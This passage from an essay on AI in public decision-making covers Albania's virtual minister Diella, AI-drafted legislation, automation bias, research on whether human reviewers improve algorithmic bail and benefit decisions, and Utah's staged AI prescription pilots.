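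Suppose a court offers Parker a machine ruling next week or a human hearing in two years. She needs money for her care now, so she accepts the machine ruling. Whether she chose freely depends largely on why the human court is so slow. The European Court of Human Rights considered a related problem in 2018, when the speed skater Claudia Pechstein argued that she had to accept arbitration to compete. The court agreed and held that she had not freely given up her Article 6 rights. It might reach the same conclusion about a state that let its human courts deteriorate and then offered machines as the quick alternative. But banning machine rulings would not help Parker unless someone also paid for more judges.

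### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher calls a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions an "algocracy". Most democrats resist rule by experts, even if some people reliably know better than others which policies are good, because they think people who must obey a decision should be able to take part in it and understand it. Danaher extends this objection to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). As public bodies come to rely on systems that work well but that few people can follow, their decisions may lose legitimacy even as they improve.

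Danaher gives two reasons why people may not understand how a decision-making system works. A government may hide how it works, which disclosure can fix, or the system may be too complicated to understand even when people can see all of it. The second worries him more. People could resist such systems, but they would then give up the better decisions. They could instead accommodate them, such as by adding human reviewers or giving citizens tools of their own. Danaher doubts that either response would work well.

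People already live under tax codes and interest rates that most of them don't understand. Danaher could answer that other people do understand them and can explain or attack them in public, whereas nobody may fully understand a large model. Language models complicate the argument because anyone can use them to get an explanation of a policy at whatever level suits that person. This could increase participation, but it could also make citizens depend on one system to explain another's decisions.

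### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet to handle public procurement and rid it of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. The state's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft. On screen it appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

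Parliament approved the new government on 18 September with 82 votes out of 140, after a video in which Diella replied to complaints that it was unconstitutional. The constitution allows anyone who can stand for parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens can stand. The president's decree avoided the problem by making Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella was legally a project of the prime minister with a ministerial title.

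In October Rama joked that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, meaning assistants that would follow debates for each of his party's members of parliament. The information technology agency had built Diella, a minister described as incorruptible. In December anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's head and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

The suspicions concerned the officials' own conduct and do not prove that anyone tampered with Diella. But a program that cannot be bribed is only as trustworthy as the people who can change its instructions, write the tender conditions or choose the data it uses. A court can try a human minister who takes a bribe, but if someone tampered with a virtual minister, investigators would first have to find out who had altered what. Software could still be very useful in procurement without a seat in the cabinet, for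 example by flagging tenders written to suit one bidder.

### Who writes the law

Machines already write some laws. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He had kept this quiet because he feared his colleagues would otherwise refuse to vote on it. The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent but later softened his view.

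Elected members rarely write their own bills. Civil servants, party staff and lobbyists write them, and the members' votes turn them into law. By that standard the ordinance was as valid as any other, and nobody seems to have found fault with its contents. Rosário's secrecy is more troubling, since a councillor who knew where the text came from might have read it more closely. A legislature can require members to disclose who or what drafted a bill, which would be just as useful when a lobbyist wrote it.

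In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that will use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes to them. The government expects this to speed up lawmaking by 70 percent. Faster lawmaking can reduce the time bills waste in a parliament, but it can also give opponents less time to find flaws. The Emirates' national assembly already provides little of that scrutiny because it is only advisory.

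Heads of government also use these systems for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion, and critics replied that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Human advisers are unelected too, but one company's model may be advising many governments at once, so a slant in its answers could reach all of them.

### Consent, representation and removal

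Voters could in principle knowingly choose a machine. In the 2024 British general election, businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to vote in Parliament according to policies that an AI version of himself developed with local people. He received 179 votes. If he had won, Endacott himself would have held the seat and been free to ignore the AI's policies.

A majority for AI Steve would not have settled the question, because consent isn't all that matters. An election also binds those who voted against the winner, and they accept this partly because they can stand for office themselves and try to win next time. They could still do so with a machine in office, unless it held that office permanently because it governed well. Representation therefore seems to require more clearly that offices stay open to citizens than that every adviser or drafter be human.

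Parliaments dismiss ministers to replace bad ones and to make the others careful. A program is easier to replace than a minister because it has no party faction or regional base, but the threat of dismissal does not make it careful, so the pressure has to fall on whoever controls it. The Albanian decree named Rama as that person. Voters could hold him responsible for Diella's tenders, but only as part of judging everything his government does. A procurement minister's resignation is a more precise way to hold someone responsible for tenders.

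### An individual's right or a limit on institutions?

An individual right to a human decision, which the affected person can use or waive, does not suit ministers. A company that loses a tender can demand reasons and a review, but it has no stronger claim to a human procurement minister than any other taxpayer has. A rule that ministers must be human limits the institution, like a minimum age for office, and no individual can waive it. Lamberti's *Costituzionalismo digitale, poteri delle piattaforme, intelligenza artificiale e democrazia* describes constitutional law as the science of founding and limiting legitimate power, and rules about who may govern belong to the founding part.

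Parker's interest in being heard by a person is her own, so if she would rather have a quick answer from a machine, it is hard to see why others should stop her, provided Rodgers agrees and neither of them is under pressure. But courts also develop the law for people who are not parties to the case. Crootof warns of "technological-legal lock-in", in which writing rules into software makes them harder to change, so the law stops adapting as society does. Vos gives similar reasons for keeping humans in charge of developing legal principles and of final appeals about basic rights.

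Language models are easier to redirect than the software Crootof had in mind, so one could be told to reconsider old rules. But whoever decided when it should do so would be making law. The parties' consent cannot justify making law this way. A machine's ruling on Parker's damages affects her, Rodgers and his insurer, but a ruling that Kansas may cap damages at all would bind every later accident victim in the state, none of whom agreed to let a machine decide.

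## Does human review change what the machine decides?

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that the company's software tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it dismissed anyone automatically, and said supervisors could override the system. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff, dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Without knowing how many other dismissals supervisors stopped, an outsider can't tell whether they were checking the software's decisions or simply approving them.

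Any legal right to a human decision, from Article 22 of the GDPR to California's SB 947, gives people little protection if the reviewer agrees with whatever the machine produces. The law can require a reviewer, but it is uncertain whether that reviewer will question the machine's output.

### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the term "quasi-automation" for the worst case of human review, in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated process. He warned that an organisation could escape the rules on automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve", though Amsterdam's appeal court did not let Uber do this.

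The person who clicks may also take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in the same year. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside; in Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system. Suppose a housing officer has ninety seconds for each file and signs a refusal that leaves a family homeless. The agency can discipline her without changing the software, the supplier or the ninety-second target.

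*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) makes a similar complaint about content moderation. Platforms expect moderators to take responsibility for decisions but give them strict instructions and little power, and software has already chosen which posts they see.

Sometimes the software protects the human from blame instead. A judge who releases a defendant on a risk tool's advice has an excuse if the defendant commits another crime. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to the judges. If so, part of the change came from judges having less to fear rather than from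 their being better informed.

### Why people defer to software

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the software did not flag. London police who used live facial recognition made the first mistake. They judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, as Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

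Researchers first studied the problem in cockpits, hospitals and military control rooms. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of this work, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. An official with a long queue of files is therefore more likely to miss the software's mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Language models may make it worse because they explain their advice fluently. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT.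 For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make it harder for a reviewer to stay alert for the rest.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with a total of 1,509 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them careful, but participants in the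 two earlier experiments behaved the same way. When people follow an algorithm, they may sometimes be relying on it as they would on a person's advice.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Reviewers who disagree with the software do not necessarily improve its decisions. Bail provides some of the best evidence, because a court eventually learns whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they may overrule. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of such misconduct.

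Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges face similar defendants. How defendants behaved after lenient judges released them therefore gives some idea of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. Angelova and her co-authors used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if defendants had been released based on the score. They kept each judge's release rate the same, so that a judge could not do badly in the comparison just by being lenient.

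Overruling the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the software when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than choosing at random. The remaining 10 percent beat it. These judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the score did not include. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release before trial.

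A randomised trial suggests the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2024) reports that showing a judge a risk assessment did not improve decisions about cash bail, but that replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made those decisions worse. The two studies used different tools and measures, so a court that wants to know whether its judges or its risk score do better will have to test them.

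Most of these scores are not very good at prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools. When comparing a defendant who went on to misbehave with one who did not, the tools ranked the first as riskier between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of the tools rely on simple statistics rather than modern machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often overrule them, though there is little evidence on when this helps.

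Reviewers' behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. Public pressure can also change behaviour. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed.

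### Are two heads better than one?

Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, compared this kind of evidence with 41 policies on human oversight of government software. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed officials' discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and for its suppliers to avoid responsibility.

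*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of the first claim. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

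Vaccaro and her co-authors report the differences in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare scores from different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So if the law says an official must decide, giving her AI advice will usually help, but adding an official may do harm where the software could have decided by itself.

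Whether human review helps depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the difference, since both used the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
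|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who cannot spot a fake review is unlikely to know when the software has missed one. On average, having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference, although lawmakers often rely on explanations to make oversight work.

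The results varied a great deal, and many participants were students or online workers rather than officials. The experiments also predate today's models. AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, so one would expect human review to turn out as it did with the hotel reviews in more cases. However, an official who can telephone the applicant can get information that the participants generally lacked.

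### Accuracy and a hearing

All of these studies test whether human involvement makes decisions more accurate. Clyde points out that people who demand a human decision often also want a hearing where they can argue their case and get a justification.

Human review can correct mistakes and give claimants a hearing, but an office can provide one without the other. An expert who checks anonymous files might correct hundreds of mistakes without any claimant knowing she exists. An official might listen to a claimant for an hour but have no power to change the refusal. Wanda Taylor, the Arkansas housing official, provided both when she checked the applicant's ankle.

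The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether people are owed a hearing. It does help show the harm a hearing might do if the listener overrules good decisions. A reviewer who is poor at spotting errors in files might still judge well after talking to the person concerned, since the conversation could give her a fact missing from the file.

### Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

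Suppose a national agency's software refuses 10,000 claims a day, 400 of them wrongly. Reviewers cost $50 an hour.

The agency could have someone check every refusal. At six minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Working that quickly, they would catch 30 percent of the 400 wrong refusals, which would help 120 people. They would also overturn 1 percent of the 9,600 correct refusals, which would create 96 new mistakes.

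Or it could wait for appeals. Of the people it wrongly refused, 100 appeal, which is a quarter of them. Another 400 people appeal refusals that were justified. Reviewers spend half an hour on each case and talk to the claimant. They correct 70 of the 100 wrongful refusals and mistakenly overturn 20 of the 400 justified ones.

Finally, it could pick 200 refusals at random and spend half an hour on each file. About eight of the refusals would be wrong. The reviewers would find six of those, but they would also wrongly overturn two correct refusals.

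| Method | Hours a day | Cost a day | Mistakes caught | New mistakes | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Quick review of all | 1,000 | $50,000 | 120 | 96 | 376 |
| Review on appeal | 250 | $12,500 | 70 | 20 | 350 |
| Random sample | 100 | $5,000 | 6 | 2 | 396 |

The quick review costs four times as much as appeals and leaves more mistakes. If reviewers caught fewer than 24 percent of the mistakes, it would add more than it removed. It is even less useful when the software is more accurate. If the software made only 100 mistakes a day, the same reviewers would catch 30 and add 99, leaving 169. A slower review could be well worth having. If half an hour per file let reviewers catch three quarters of the original 400 mistakes, while still overturning 1 percent of correct refusals, only 196 mistakes would remain, at a cost of $250,000 a day.

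Appeals give 500 people a hearing but do nothing for the 300 who were wrongly refused and never complained. Sampling offers no hearings and corrects few of each day's mistakes, but over twenty working days the reviewers would find about 120, enough to look for patterns. If a third of all mistakes came from one fault, such as misreading a date on a form, fixing it would prevent about 133 wrongful refusals every day. Appeals and sampling together would cost $17,500, about a third as much as the quick review.

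These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the ranking. An agency choosing between the methods would need to know how many mistakes its own reviewers catch and how many they add.

### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah is trying several of these methods in turn. The state can temporarily waive some of its rules so that companies can test AI, and it has used this power to let software prescribe medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) describes a Nolla Health app that issues new prescriptions for acne and costs from $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the app uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not cover severe acne.

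Two earlier pilots cover only renewals. Doctronic's system handles nearly 200 common medicines, and Legion's handles psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. In all three pilots, doctors start by approving every prescription and review less as the software proves reliable.

| Pilot | A doctor approves beforehand | A doctor reviews afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | A stage covering 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly review of a sample |
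| Legion: psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic: general renewals | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | Renewals in the second phase, soon after issue | Random sample of about 10% |

Legion can advance to each new stage only if doctors agree with its software often enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Patients can ask for a human at any point, so the design combines sampling with review on request.

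Staged review suits acne cream because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can usually correct it before it does much harm. But the numbers are small, and if 100 prescriptions produce no serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 1,250 prescriptions without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.25 percent. Sampling can also miss rare faults. If ten of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a random 10 percent sample has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

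A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations, but doctors who see the software's answer first may go along with it because of automation bias. Disagreement isn't always a mistake, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams. To account for this, Utah sensibly asks companies, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, to compare how often doctors disagree with the AI and with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison would be more convincing if the doctors had written down their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

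In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review will become "episodic rather than continuous".

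After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Federal law may also be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal permission, a requirement Utah cannot waive.

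### Who gets a person?

Human attention is expensive, so organisations may save it for people who matter to them. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* uses the term for the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and get personal treatment instead. For example, software may flag poor families for possible child mistreatment after they seek mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Richer families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions do not appear in the data. On social media, governments and famous users can get human review where ordinary users have their posts removed automatically.

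Dealing with a machine is sometimes better than dealing with a person. Lévesque points out that frequent travellers were the first to use automated border gates, while everyone else queued for an officer. The privileged can choose between them. If software becomes clearly better than officials at some decision, choosing an official may be a poor use of that privilege, except for people who expect the official to bend the rules for them.

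Some designs send disadvantaged people to a human by default. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that withhold a prediction when it is too uncertain, leaving an official to decide without it. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are scarce in the data. A recent immigrant with a thin credit history may therefore wait longer for a loan and depend more on which officer gets the file. Sargeant and colleagues think this could amount to unlawful discrimination in Britain. They prefer to show the officer the prediction with a yellow warning flag, but concede that it is uncertain whether this would improve decisions.

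A universal right to human review would narrow the gap only if the state or the company paid for enough reviewers. Otherwise, most of the benefit would go to people who could afford a lawyer or wait a long time.

### Who made the decision?

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish actual from apparent human involvement in decisions. In "skeuomorphic humanity", a person seems to be in charge but a machine decides. In "faux automation", people secretly do work that looks automatic. Either can mislead someone who wants to challenge a decision. If the refusal of a claim carries an official's name, for example, the claimant may dispute the official's judgment when the real problem is a setting in the software.

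Many decisions now fall somewhere between human and machine. Suppose an official asks a language model to summarise a 200-page file, reads the two-page summary carefully and refuses the claim. She has thought about it and would defend the refusal as her own. But if the summary left out a letter from the claimant's doctor, that omission may have determined the outcome before she started reading. *The right to human decision* warns that such hybrids will make human and machine decisions harder to tell apart.

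A good way to test whether human review matters is to change the software's recommendation in some practice cases and see whether the official's decision changes with it. This is better than counting how often she disagrees with the software, because if she approves 99 percent of its recommendations, the software may be very accurate or she may not be checking them. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An agency could add files with known mistakes to the queue and remove them before anyone acted on them. If reviewers missed most of the mistakes, it would be fair to call the process automated, even if a person signed the decision letters.

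### When review has worked

Human review succeeds most consistently when reviewers have relevant information that the software lacks. The bail judges who beat the risk score appear to have done so by using such information well. Green acknowledges that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of a risk tool's mistakes. They could consult other information about the family as well as the score. But extra information isn't enough by itself, because the less successful judges also had it and used it badly.

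Having people decide before they see the software's answer also reduced over-reliance in experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But the reviewer then has to do the whole job, which takes up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. An agency could reserve the method for appeals and random samples, where it needs an independent opinion most.

Explanations can help reviewers catch a machine's mistakes when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a refusal cites the wrong date of birth, but she will struggle to confirm that 43 factors add up to a high risk of fraud. In the second case, an explanation may only make her trust the machine more.

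Reviewers also need to be good at the task, and it may not be possible to tell from their CVs which ones are. The successful bail judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, so a court could identify them only by checking how their decisions turned out. Angelova and her co-authors suggest teaching other judges what the best ones look at, and limiting the discretion of those who don't improve.

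Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using software for serious decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the software is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not start using the software until it had approval. This would be slow, and for a minor tool the effort might outweigh the harm from the tool's mistakes. For bail or child protection, the delay and effort seem reasonable, since an agency that cannot say how many errors its reviewers catch has no basis for telling people that a human will protect them.
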